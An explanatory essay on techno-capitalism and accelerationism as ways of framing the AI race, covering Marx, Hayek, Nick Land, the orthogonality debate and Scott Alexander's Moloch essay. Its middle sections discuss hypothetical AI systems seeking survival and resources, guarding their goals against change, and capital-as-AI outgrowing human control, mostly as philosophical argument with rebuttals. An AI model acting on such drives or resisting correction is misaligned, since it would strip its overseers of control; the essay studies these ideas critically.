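# Techno-capitalism and the accelerationist framing of the AI race

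## The argument in outline and the ideas it needs

Techno-capitalism is an economy in which profit pays for new technology, which in turn raises profit. Writers who see technology and capital as one self-reinforcing process call it techno-capital. Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify the technological and economic processes of capitalism, either to get beyond capitalism or to go further into it. These ideas descend from Karl Marx through the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and the British philosopher Nick Land. Since 2022 they have had a popular form in effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI and markets to develop as fast as possible.

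These ideas are now meant to explain the AI race, the competition to be first to build more capable AI. The most visible competitors are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Investors fund the labs, suppliers such as the chip designer Nvidia sell them hardware, and cloud companies rent them data centres. These roles can overlap, as with Google, which trains its own models and has also invested in Anthropic. The labs compete for customers, and before that for researchers, chips, electricity and funding. The governments of the United States and China compete instead for military and economic advantage over each other, so an explanation that fits a company may not fit a state.

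### Three claims that people run together

Talk of techno-capital usually mixes a description, an evaluation and a criticism. The description is that market competition drives the AI race, whatever the people in it want. The evaluation is that faster development is good. The criticism is that AI development extends capitalism and inherits its faults, including the power of owners over workers.

The description, the evaluation and the criticism each need their own evidence. We can test the description by asking how much the pace of AI development would change if every frontier lab had a more cautious leader. The evaluation depends on how AI will benefit and harm people, including any existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The criticism depends on whether the harms come from private ownership and wage labour, or would come with AI under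 any economic system.

A person can hold any one of these ideas without the others. A safety researcher may think that competition drives the labs and therefore dread the outcome, but not object to capitalism elsewhere. A doctor may want AI sooner because it could cure diseases, but believe that the pace of progress depends on public funding and a few hundred determined people. A trade unionist may see AI as the newest way for owners to hold down wages, but blame particular executives who could have chosen otherwise and have no opinion about how fast AI should be developed.

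The description and the evaluation are in some tension. If competition sets the pace whatever anyone wants, campaigning for more speed is as pointless as campaigning for less. An accelerationist who campaigns must think that human choices still matter somewhere, if only because regulators could slow things down. And a process isn't good just because nobody can stop it, as the example of a drought shows.

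### Money that has to grow

The classic source for the description is Marx's *Capital Volume One*, which distinguishes two ways in which money and goods change hands. A peasant who sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds turns a commodity into money and then into another commodity (C-M-C). A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 turns money into a commodity and then into more money (M-C-M′, where M′ = M + ΔM). Marx calls the increment ΔM surplus value. Money becomes capital through this second movement.

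The peasant trades to get something to wear, but the merchant's sequence has no purpose outside itself. Since £110 differs from £100 only in amount, any reason for advancing £100 is an equally good reason for advancing £110. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits, and that a person acts as a capitalist only to the extent that their sole motive is to gain ever more wealth. He calls such a person "capital personified".

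*Capital Volume II* gives the fuller circuit, M-C...P...C′-M′. The capitalist buys labour as well as goods, uses both in production (P), and sells a product worth more than what went into it. For Marx the difference comes from workers, who produce more value than they receive in wages. Buying cheap and selling dear would not explain the extra money in an economy as a whole. A frontier lab follows the same outline. It uses investors' money to buy chips, electricity and researchers' time, turns these into a model through training, and sells access to the model, hoping to make more than was invested.

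The circuit contains no stopping point, but nothing so far forces anyone to repeat it, and the merchant could retire on £110. Marx argues that competition forces an owner who stays in business to keep expanding. In a later chapter he writes that each capitalist feels the laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws", and must keep extending his capital to preserve it. The capitalist shares the miser's passion for wealth, but in the miser it is a personal quirk, while in the capitalist it is the effect of a social mechanism "of which he is but one of the wheels".

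A simple example shows how the pressure works. Suppose a product sells for 10 and every firm makes it for 8, earning 2 per unit. One firm finds a method that costs 6, so it earns 4 while its rivals still earn 2. The rivals then copy the method and undercut one another, and the price falls to 8.

| Stage | Price | Profit with the new method | Profit with the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the innovation | 10 | – | 2 |
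| One firm innovates | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Others copy and the price falls | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The firms that copied are earning 2 again, and buyers have a cheaper product. The firm that didn't change has lost its whole profit of 2, so it has none to spend on the next machine. Its owner may have been content with 2, but can no longer earn it.

Marx works through a similar case. An article normally costs a shilling, or twelve pence. One capitalist doubles the productivity of labour and cuts the cost to ninepence. To sell twice as many articles, he prices them at tenpence, below the going rate but above his own cost, and his daily surplus rises from one shilling to three. Competition then forces his rivals to adopt the method, and the extra gain vanishes once the method is general.

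The result depends on assumptions that real markets only partly meet. Rivals must be able to copy, which patents or secrecy may prevent. The price must fall. The laggard must also live on its own profits, since a company whose investors will cover years of losses can hold out for a long time. Marx leaves some room for will too. He calls the division of surplus value between the owner's consumption and new investment the owner's "deliberate act", and describes rich manufacturers torn between accumulating and enjoying themselves. So competition penalizes some choices without determining every one. The penalty depends only on cost, so a company that cuts its cost from 8 to 6 by leaving out a safety test gains the same advantage as one that does so with a better machine.

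### Knowledge in machines and knowledge in prices

Competition explains why firms keep buying machines. Marx discusses what the machines then do to the economy in some pages of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that he wrote in 1857–58 and never published. Readers have called these pages the "Fragment on Machines" since the early 1960s, according to *General Intellect*, an account of the Fragment's best-known term. The Fragment matters here because later accelerationists consider it a precursor to their ideas, and because it can sound like a description of AI.

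Marx argues that a worker using a tool supplies the skill and strength, but in an automatic system of machinery the skill is in the machine, and the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. The science that makes the machine work is no longer in the worker's head. The accumulated knowledge of what Marx calls the "social brain" is now built into equipment that somebody else owns, and it acts on the worker as an alien power.

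Marx goes on to argue in the *Grundrisse* that as industry develops, wealth comes to depend less on hours worked and more on the state of science and its application. Knowledge becomes "a direct force of production", and the conditions of social life come under the control of the "general intellect", roughly the shared knowledge of a society put to work. Yet capital still measures wealth in labour time while cutting labour time to a minimum. Marx calls this a "moving contradiction" and expects it to end badly for capitalism: "production based on exchange value breaks down". The time that machines save could then go to everyone's free development. He adds that machines are not capital by nature and would stay just as useful under another form of ownership.

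A model trained on a large part of what people have written does look like a social brain turned into private equipment, but the breakdown Marx predicted may not follow. A forecast about AI based on the Fragment relies on a draft, and there is a good case that Marx later changed his mind. Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that Marx had not yet worked out the concepts he needed, above all relative surplus value, the gain that comes from shortening the part of the day in which workers produce the equivalent of their own wages. In the notebooks, Marx could see that machinery was spreading but could explain only vaguely why it suited capital. In *Capital*, he explains that machinery cheapens the goods workers live on, and therefore labour itself, which leaves a larger share of each day as surplus. On that account, the spread of machinery is a normal part of capitalism and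 not a sign that it is ending. *Marx against Marx*, another close reading, holds that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment), that the general intellect is secondary, and that these pages are out of step with the rest of Marx's thought.

An economy stores knowledge that no single person has, both in its machines and in its prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asks how a society can use facts that exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits in many heads, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or a ship is sailing half empty. In his example, a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, so the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. Tens of thousands of users economise or switch to substitutes, then to substitutes for the substitutes, and hardly any of them know why tin became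 scarcer. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He argues that no central board could collect all the facts in time, and that the price system makes it unnecessary for anyone to try.

Hayek and Marx both describe an order that moves people without anyone directing it, which Hayek calls a marvel and Marx sees as coercion. Hayek doesn't claim that a market is itself a sort of intelligence, though his picture comes close to that idea. In his account, ends belong to individuals, and prices help them pursue those ends. He denies that the best possible system has grown up by some miracle, and says only that nobody has yet designed an alternative that keeps certain advantages of the existing one. He also grants that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, which is a fair part of what is at issue in AI. A price can reflect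 only what affects buyers and sellers, so it may not change if a product endangers people who take no part in the sale.

### Loops that correct and loops that run away

The tin market is an example of negative feedback, in which a change sets off an opposing change. Scarcity of tin raises the price, the higher price reduces use, and the scarcity eases. The usual illustration is a thermostat set to 20 degrees, which turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer.

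In positive feedback, a change sets off more change in the same direction. "Positive" doesn't mean good here, since a bank run is positive feedback too. If the owner of Marx's £100 makes a 10 per cent profit in each round and reinvests all of it, the sum grows to £110, £121 and then £133.10. After n rounds it is £100 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes £200 in the eighth round. If the owner spends half of every profit, growth drops to 5 per cent and the sum doesn't double until the fifteenth round. Competition affects this choice between spending and reinvesting. In *The Laws of Motion*, the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel describes a "snowball logic" in which capital produces surplus value, which becomes more capital. He thinks that without competition "the fire of growth would burn out".

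Digital businesses have further loops of this kind. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, describe one in which more users generate more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that an AI model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a firm with many users can spread the development cost across them, and its lead may grow.

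Real economies contain both kinds of loop, sometimes in the same event. In the example with prices of 10 and 8, copying wiped out the innovator's extra profit, which is negative feedback on one firm's lead. The same copying also lowered costs across the industry and left every firm looking for the next method. Runaway loops also slow when something runs short, such as electricity, chips or customers. The idea of techno-capital assumes that the self-reinforcing loops will dominate for long enough to matter. Whether they do depends on the sizes and speeds of the loops, which can't be worked out from the concept of feedback alone.

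### What "value" means in "value-maximising"

People who want AI companies left alone sometimes describe them, or markets in general, as value-maximising. "Value" here can mean three things. Financial value is the return to an investor, the gap between M and M′. Labour value, in Marx's theory, is the labour time that a society needs on average to produce a thing. Most economists now reject this theory as an explanation of prices, though critics of AI companies still draw on it. Moral value is whatever is actually good, for people or anything else that matters morally.

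Profit and labour value can move in opposite directions. In Marx's example, once every producer has adopted the method, an article that was worth a shilling is worth ninepence because it takes less labour to make. The capitalists cut its labour value in pursuit of profit. Marx uses this to solve an old riddle, why people who care only about exchange value keep trying to lower it. His answer is that they care about the surplus, not the value of the article itself. By the same reasoning, a fully automated economy could pay enormous returns on goods that contain almost no labour value.

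Profit also doesn't measure moral value, since a company could make the same profit from bread or landmines. Profit is often evidence that a seller has given people something they want, as a defender of markets can reply, but it weighs wants by the money behind them and leaves out anyone who is neither buying nor selling. Anyone who claims that something is for the best because it maximises returns therefore has to argue that the two coincide in the case at hand.

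## Capitalism as an artificial intelligence: Nick Land and the left reply, 1972–2017

Marx expected capitalism to break down under the same pressures that make it grow. In 1972 the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked whether capitalism's opponents should therefore push it further. The question takes up only a few lines of *Anti-Oedipus*, their long book about desire, madness and capitalism. The British philosopher Nick Land developed those lines into the argument that capitalism is an artificial intelligence that is still assembling itself.

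### "In the movement of the market"

Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary, if any. Opponents of capitalism could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin was advising Third World countries to do. Or they could go further "in the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization", since perhaps that movement hasn't gone far enough. Deleuze and Guattari credit Nietzsche with the advice to "accelerate the process". Land reprints the passage in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) and says it recurs in all later accelerationist discussion.

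Deterritorialisation is their word for the loosening of fixed social forms. A farming family, for example, may be forbidden by custom to sell its land, owe work to a lord and marry its children within the village. Then the land acquires a price, and the children leave to earn wages in a city. Money now determines who works where, as custom and rank used to. Decoding is the part of this change in which things lose their customary meanings, as when ancestral land becomes a number of acres at a price per acre. Capitalism also ties people down again, as when the children in the city end up with a mortgage, a passport and a boss. Deleuze and Guattari call this reterritorialisation.

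The passage therefore leaves open whether going further means having more markets or loosening the forms that capitalism itself relies on, such as private property. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy* of two books on accelerationism, gives the historical background. After the French revolt of May 1968, some thinkers on the left lost faith in rational planning by a socialist state and hoped instead to free desire by pushing capitalism's own loosening to the point of collapse. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard predicted in 1972 that capitalism would perish "through excess" and not from bad conscience. Two years later he claimed, notoriously, that nineteenth-century workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of industrial labour, which freed them from village life.

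Land finds an older precedent in Marx, who said in an 1848 speech that he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". Marx's reasoning depends on that prediction, and if free trade instead makes capitalism more secure, a revolutionary should oppose it. Land avoids this difficulty by giving up the revolutionary's goal. He treats destroying capitalism and intensifying it as the same thing, and expects no revolution beyond capitalism's constant destruction of its own earlier forms.

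### From trade to intelligence

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and was a leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that drew on cybernetics, science fiction and rave music. Guariento (2017), in *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land*, separates this period from an earlier one, when Land worked mainly on Kant, Freud and the French writer Georges Bataille. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a profile of Land, reports that he gave his best-known talk, *Meltdown*, at ten in the morning to an audience worn out by a rave the night before. The profile also describes him lying on the floor at a 1996 conference, reciting cut-up poetry over jungle music.

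The essays of those years are about as easy to follow as this suggests. *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of Land's writings, includes both *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994), and they mix argument with science fiction. *Machinic Desire* opens with a scene from the film *Blade Runner*. The essay of 2017 is much clearer. Together they contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

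1. Trade pays for machines and machines produce more to trade, so each speeds up the other.
2. As this circuit tightens, it depends less on decisions made outside it.
3. The circuit has no purpose beyond its own growth.
4. People are therefore its temporary hosts, and it will do without them when something else can carry it.
5. What the circuit is building is machinery that thinks as well as works, so the history of capitalism is the early history of an AI.

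Land starts from the difference between feedback that corrects a change and feedback that amplifies it. He equates the first with territorialisation and the second with deterritorialisation, which he calls "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about". This turns a word about social customs into an engineering term. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a study of capital in Land's philosophy, notes that *Anti-Oedipus* distinguishes its "machines" from ordinary technical and cybernetic ones. Land nevertheless counted Deleuze and Guattari among the great cyberneticians.

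Land uses greed to show that the circuit doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In *Machinic Desire* he asks what could be more impersonal than a wealthy capitalist striving to double $10 billion. Nobody needs the second ten billion, so Land takes the wish for it as a sign that the person has become part of a feedback loop. This is close to Marx's picture of the capitalist as a wheel in a mechanism. Land adds that even this capitalist is disappearing, as automated finance takes over and ownership spreads among so many anonymous shareholders that it means little. In *Meltdown* he says that investors gain from the process only by following its rule of maximising profit.

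The claim about hosts rests on an analogy with the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, carbon molecules formed with the help of the crystals, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that machines were starting to take over from living things in the same way. Land adopts the idea in *Machinic Desire*, with people as the clay. Companies now rely on people to do the work, make the decisions and buy the products, but on this view machines could eventually fill each of these roles. Land restated the idea in 2017, writing that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

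The last step depends on treating markets as a kind of thinking. In *Machinic Desire* Land calls them the "immanent intelligence" of the economy's infrastructure, meaning that the intelligence is in how the economy works rather than in a planner above it. Hayek had said that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. Land goes further and treats the market itself as a mind, though an immature one. On that view, the software in a research laboratory is only a late and visible part of an artificial intelligence that has been developing since the Renaissance. He calls capitalism's history "an invasion from the future", and the invader is an artificial intelligence.

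This has remained his central claim. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the identity in the title was the only question that had guided his interests for twenty years. "Teleological" means concerning ends or purposes, so he is claiming that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end.

### Time in Land's argument

*Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published in 2014, explains the economics behind the word "acceleration". Land takes the idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a roundabout way of producing things. Suppose a woman catches four fish a day by hand, eats three and saves one. After six days she has six fish, enough to live on for two days while she weaves a net. With the net she catches twelve fish a day.

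Land treats the fishing net as both savings and technology, and he uses "techonomic" for the process in which saving and technical improvement drive each other. He writes that acceleration "is techonomic time", which seems to mean that time is measured in rounds of saving and improvement, and that the rounds can get shorter. The woman took six days to save enough food for two days of toolmaking. With the net she can save nine fish a day, so the next such project needs less than a day of saving.

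Her rounds may not keep getting shorter. If the next useful tool is a boat that takes sixty days to build, she needs 180 fish, which take twenty days to save even with the net. The process accelerates only if her daily savings grow faster than the number of fish she needs for each new tool. Land's general description of capital doesn't establish whether they will.

In *Meltdown* he was more definite, listing the thresholds through which civilisation passes as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to 1. If they kept halving, every later threshold would fall within the year after 2011, and the series would end in 2012. Ordinary compound growth doubles at a constant interval and never reaches a final date. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," Land writes just after the list. Taken literally, this was wrong, and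 if the dates are read as fiction, as admirers may prefer, they can't count as evidence.

The phrase "invasion from the future" has attracted the most attention. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona calls the idea of time behind it "near-mystical" and sees in it a belief in retro-causality, in which later events cause earlier ones. Mackay and Avanessian, in their *Introduction* to the anthology *#Accelerate*, quote as an epigraph lines that Land wrote with the theorist Sadie Plant in 1994, including "Anastrophe is the future coming together." Something similar can happen without retro-causality, because investors who expect AI to be enormously profitable pay for chips and researchers today. Their present expectations about a machine that doesn't exist yet shape what people do.

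The CCRU used the word hyperstition for an idea that helps to make itself real. For example, a novelist imagines a device, readers grow up wanting it, some of them become engineers, and one finds the money to build it. Martel, in a dissertation, finds the theory relatively straightforward but underdeveloped, and says that even the origin of the term is uncertain. Hyperstition also has limits. Belief can make a currency valuable because its value depends on what people believe, but no amount of investment will produce a perpetual motion machine. The concept also fits badly with the rest of Land's argument. If capitalism advances partly because people believe stories about its future, then it depends partly on human belief, and different stories might change its direction.

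In his 2017 essay, Land argues that technology is changing faster while institutions still need time to deliberate, so the chance to decide anything is shrinking. By the time a public discussion of acceleration begins, he writes, it is "just in time to be too late". For example, a law that takes three years to pass arrives one generation late if the technology has a new generation every three years, and four generations late if a generation lasts nine months.

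This is a real problem for detailed rules about particular products, but less so for general rules, such as one that makes a company pay for the damage it causes, because these apply to each new generation of products. Governments can also hold back a technology until they have decided on it, as they do with new medicines. Land would probably answer that countries that wait will lose to those that don't. The argument would then be about whether institutions can cooperate rather than how slowly they work.

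### Whether intelligence has a goal of its own

If capitalism is turning into an AI, it matters what that AI will want. Land gave his answer in the 2010s on his blog *Xenosystems*, where he attacked the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The stock example is an extremely intelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

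Land starts from an argument his opponents accept, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine the same secondary goals. The machine will try to survive, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and find new methods, because these help it make paperclips or do nearly anything else. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), quotes Land's conclusion that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that in nature, final values have only ever come from means that became ends. Curiosity would be an example, since it presumably began as a way to find food and avoid danger but now leads people to study distant galaxies. Intelligence is the means that helps with every end, so Land expects self-improving minds to end up valuing it above all.

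His other argument, in the post *Will-to-Think*, changes a familiar thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and the moral is that an agent will normally protect its present goals from change. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and it might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land says that refusing this pill means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to what is right, yet anyone who defends the refusal with reasons is already relying on thought to settle the matter. He adds that minds that refuse such pills will lose to minds that take them.

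The standard reply is that wanting something as a means, however strongly, doesn't turn it into an end. A paperclip maximiser has an excellent reason to become more intelligent, since it would then make more paperclips. It has the same reason to avoid any upgrade that would make it stop caring about paperclips. On the reference site Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks this argument from stability third of six arguments for orthogonality, ordered from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones include mathematical models of agents that seem able to keep arbitrary goals stable.

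Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for a safer pill, or work out what he means by keeping his values before he takes anything. The history of evolution may count against Land. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced intelligent animals that use contraception and collect stamps. These animals seem to combine intelligence with goals that have little to do with the process that created them. Pollack grants that human values may all have come from evolution, but reaches a different conclusion from Land's. If the universe has no purpose, people are free to choose any goals, and he would choose the health and happiness of human societies.

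Land's strongest argument is about competition. Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, machines that put everything into their own growth might crowd it out. How quickly this happens depends on how much of its profit the maximiser uses for paperclips. Suppose one machine makes a 10 per cent profit each round and reinvests all of it, while a rival spends a hundredth of its profit on paperclips and so grows by 9.9 per cent. If they start equal, the first needs about 760 rounds to become twice as large as the second. The rival could grow just as fast by putting off the paperclips until the competition was over. The pressure would also end if one power could stop the race, which is roughly what the blogger Scott Alexander hoped for in his 2014 reply to Land.

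Taylor takes a position between the two in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She takes Land's view to be that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, and rejects it because the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave an agent's goals open. She also rejects the strong form of orthogonality, on which combining a goal with intelligence adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. A more intelligent mind describes the world in different terms, and its old goals may not translate. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a human office worker, but may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. If she is right, an AI's goals may well change as it learns, but not necessarily in the direction Land predicts.

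### Land's turn to neoreaction

After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai at some point in the 2000s and wrote trade travel journalism, according to The Paris End. He had already praised China's special economic zones in *Meltdown*, while disparaging a Western left he thought had become conservative. In the 2010s he joined neoreaction, a far-right authoritarian movement also known as the Dark Enlightenment. It began with the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who proposed running states like companies, under a chief executive. Neoreactionaries use the term "the Cathedral" for the universities and media that, in their view, enforce progressive opinion.

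Land belonged to the movement's faction that cared most about technology and commerce. He valued exit, the ability to leave a state or institution and start another, over trying to win arguments inside it. He rejected white nationalism but accepted the label "Social Darwinist", and wrote that everything of value comes from ruthless selection.

Readers disagree about how far this politics affects the earlier work. McKenzie Wark, in *On Nick Land* (2017), concentrates on some of the early writing and suggests reading Land "for the symptoms of the age". Tuomas sees no fundamental break. In a 1988 essay Land still hoped for a feminist revolt against capital, but from the early 1990s he consistently sided with capital. According to Tuomas, Deleuze and Guattari wanted groups of people to free themselves from capital, whereas Land wants capital to free itself from people. On that reading, neoreaction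 changed Land's method, not his aim. Land thinks democratic politics slows this process and has looked for ways to remove that restraint.

A person's politics can't show that their account of capitalism is false. But joining a political movement fits poorly with Land's claim that nobody controls the process, and so does campaigning by any accelerationist.

Land's view of AI has changed little. In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, he said that capitalism and AI are the same phenomenon and process. d'Ancona, who reports that Land now appears on American podcasts, argues that his long-held belief that "capitalism is AI" makes his ideas matter more as public debate about AI grows. Effective accelerationists have adopted some of his vocabulary, usually with a more cheerful outlook.

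### The attempt to separate technology from capital

Benjamin Noys, a British literary theorist, gave this tradition its name when he used "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for a tendency on the left that he opposed. *A Marxist heresy?* recounts that he called the Land and CCRU version "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Margaret Thatcher's supporters had said in the 1980s that there was no alternative to the market, and Land's circle reached much the same conclusion through French philosophy. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), Noys traced the enthusiasm for speed back to the Italian Futurists and to early Soviet admirers of the American assembly line. The Soviet example shows that people have wanted to accelerate industry under more than one economic system.

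The review develops an objection that applies to Land in particular. Marx could call capitalism progressive because he judged it from the standpoint of a later society that would make better use of what capitalism had built. Without that later society, change is just one new thing after another. A shop can bring out a new phone every year and still be a shop that sells phones. So rapid change can go on indefinitely without the kind of transition that Deleuze and Guattari were asking about.

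In their 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek complained that the left could no longer imagine a future, and wanted it to recover an accelerationist tendency of its own. They drew on Marx's 1859 argument that a society's property relations eventually become "fetters" on its productive powers. On this view, capitalism once drove technology forward but has begun to hold it back. Williams and Srnicek proposed to keep the existing infrastructure and repurpose it "towards common ends".

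A large retailer's software, for example, predicts how many nappies each town will need next week and sends lorries to deliver them. At present it serves the retailer's profits, but in principle a public body could use much the same forecasts and lorries to supply families according to need. Williams and Srnicek thought that a left which rejected such tools in favour of small local alternatives would give up the best ones it had.

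The reviewer has some sympathy for this plan but doubts that acceleration has much to do with it. The important word in the manifesto is "repurposing", an idea socialists have discussed under other names for a century. Williams and Srnicek also say that acceleration must be "navigational", but the reviewer replies that speeding up and steering are different things, since a driver who notices the car is on the wrong road will probably slow down to turn.

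Land objects that technology and capital can't be separated, as he had argued twenty years earlier in *Machinic Desire*. If markets supply the economy's intelligence, removing them to free the productive machinery is like removing part of someone's brain to free them from false beliefs. The retailer's software uses data about what people buy at various prices. Once the goods are free, those data no longer show how much people want nappies compared with other things. This is essentially Hayek's argument against central planning, and Williams and Srnicek need to answer it.

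But it doesn't prove that the two are inseparable. A public body could keep prices and change who owns the lorries. It could also collect better information about need than sales provide, since sales figures don't record the needs of a family that can't afford nappies. And some important technology began outside the market. The US Department of Defense paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, without any plan to sell it. Land was aware of the general problem, and in *Meltdown* he dismissed manned space flight as "a stunt", which may be fair to the moon landings but would be hard to say of the internet.

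In 2017 Land argued that anything that can keep accelerating society "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so an accelerationism opposed to capital can be "confidently dismissed". He thought that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialist politics. He wrote that younger "unconditional" accelerationists, who identified with neither the left nor the right, had taken up the accelerationist project.

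### Can Land's claim be false?

The short argument works only because Land defines capital as "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor". The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* examines his thesis using Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic propositions. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, since anyone who understands the words can see that it is true. "All bachelors are untidy" is synthetic, since we would have to observe bachelors to find out whether it is true. On Land's definition, the claim that only capital can accelerate society is analytic. No event could count against it, because anything that accelerated society would be capital by definition.

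The definition also changes what the word applies to, as a few cases show.

| Case | If capital is whatever accelerates society | If capital is private wealth invested for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories under a five-year plan | Capital, if they speed up industry | Not capital |
| A public laboratory whose work speeds up computing | Capital | Not capital |
| A family shop with a steady profit and no wish to grow | Not capital | Capital |

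A left accelerationist could accept Land's definition of "capital" and keep the same position, since a publicly owned industry that accelerated society would also count as capital. To rule that out, Land needs to use the word in its ordinary sense and give some evidence that only private investment keeps technology advancing. The Soviet factories and the public laboratory are at least apparent counterexamples to that claim.

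Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whose work appeared in the *#Accelerate* anthology, makes a broader version of the complaint. He is openly polemical in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), and justifies this by saying that politeness becomes complicity when "a position immunizes itself against reasons". Land does sometimes argue this way. In his 2017 essay, he treats the wish to slow the process down as confirmation that it is out of control, and slowness to understand it as confirmation that time is running out.

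Land's step from feedback to purpose has a separate weakness. He says that the circuit has "no conceivable meaning beside self-amplification", and shortly afterwards that "Its only purpose is itself." These are different claims. A forest fire amplifies itself by heating nearby trees, which catch fire and heat more trees. It has no meaning beyond that, but nobody would say that it is trying to spread. If a river stops it, it doesn't look for another way across. The hydrogen bomb, Land's own example of explosive feedback, also has no purposes except those of the people who built it.

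Markets do better than fires on this test. The buyers in Hayek's tin market found substitutes, so something in a market gets around obstacles. This is the best evidence for Land's view, and Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, accordingly describes Land's capitalism as a process that learns and mutates. But it is the individual buyers who notice the shortage and look for alternatives. The behaviour of the market as a whole suggests that it has no consistent goal. Firms spend heavily on undoing each other's work, and financial crises destroy wealth that an agent bent on growth would have protected. A market is more like natural selection than like a mind. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without wanting anything, and it has also driven most of the species that ever lived to extinction.

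The claim that capital is becoming independent is also questionable. A company needs courts to enforce its contracts, power stations to run its machines and a climate in which both can function. Tuomas accepts that automation is real and that Land describes important tendencies, but sets the climate crisis against Land's vision of an approaching technological singularity. Acceleration can use up the conditions it depends on. Land may reply that a more intelligent system will solve such problems in time. It might, but positive feedback alone doesn't ensure this, since a process that feeds itself, such as a forest fire, can still run out of fuel.

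Land did get something important right about AI. In 1994, many researchers were still writing programs that followed explicit rules. In *Meltdown*, he dismissed these as "caged" and backed connectionism, which trains networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. He expected such systems to escape both theory and prediction, so that "No one knows what to expect." Today's leading models are neural networks, and their developers can't fully explain or predict what they do. Land's forecast was better than those of many AI researchers of the time. But someone who thinks companies are merely groups of people looking for profitable products could have made the same forecast, so its success doesn't help us choose between that view and Land's.

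## Competition as a trap no one chose, 2014–2021

Land welcomed a process that he thought would eventually do without people. Many writers on AI risk accept much of his description of competition but want to bring that competition under control. In *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2014) asks why people maintain arrangements they all dislike. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who stands for modern civilisation in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name as an explicit metaphor for competition that nobody controls.

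His general rule is that people competing on one measure find they can do better on it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so drive out those who refuse. Once everyone has given it up, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost the thing they valued.

One of his examples is a colony of rats on an island full of food. At first the rats have time for art, but they multiply until the island can feed no more of them. Some rats then abandon art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of these rats die in each generation, so eventually no rat makes art, even if none of them dislikes it, and any group that tries to revive it dies out.

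In another example, competition at first gives customers and workers some protection. An Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans must compete with other plantations to survive. It can't let its coffee get much worse or treat its workers too badly, because customers or workers would leave. This changes if someone discovers a pesticide that raises yields but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing why, if a baby boom brings five applicants for every job, or if robots become able to pick coffee. In each case, owners can profit by giving up something people value, and an owner who keeps paying for it loses to those who don't. A new technology can therefore set profit against moral value after the two have coincided for a long time, even if no one becomes greedier.

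Alexander then gives four reasons why so much of what people value has survived. Resources are sometimes plentiful, as they were for the first rats. Competition also runs into physical limits, since workers who never sleep soon produce less. Companies and politicians need customers, workers and voters, so they must offer them something. Finally, people coordinate through laws, guilds, customs and governments. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, most obviously when robots can replace workers. He doubts that coordination will be strong enough to make up for this.

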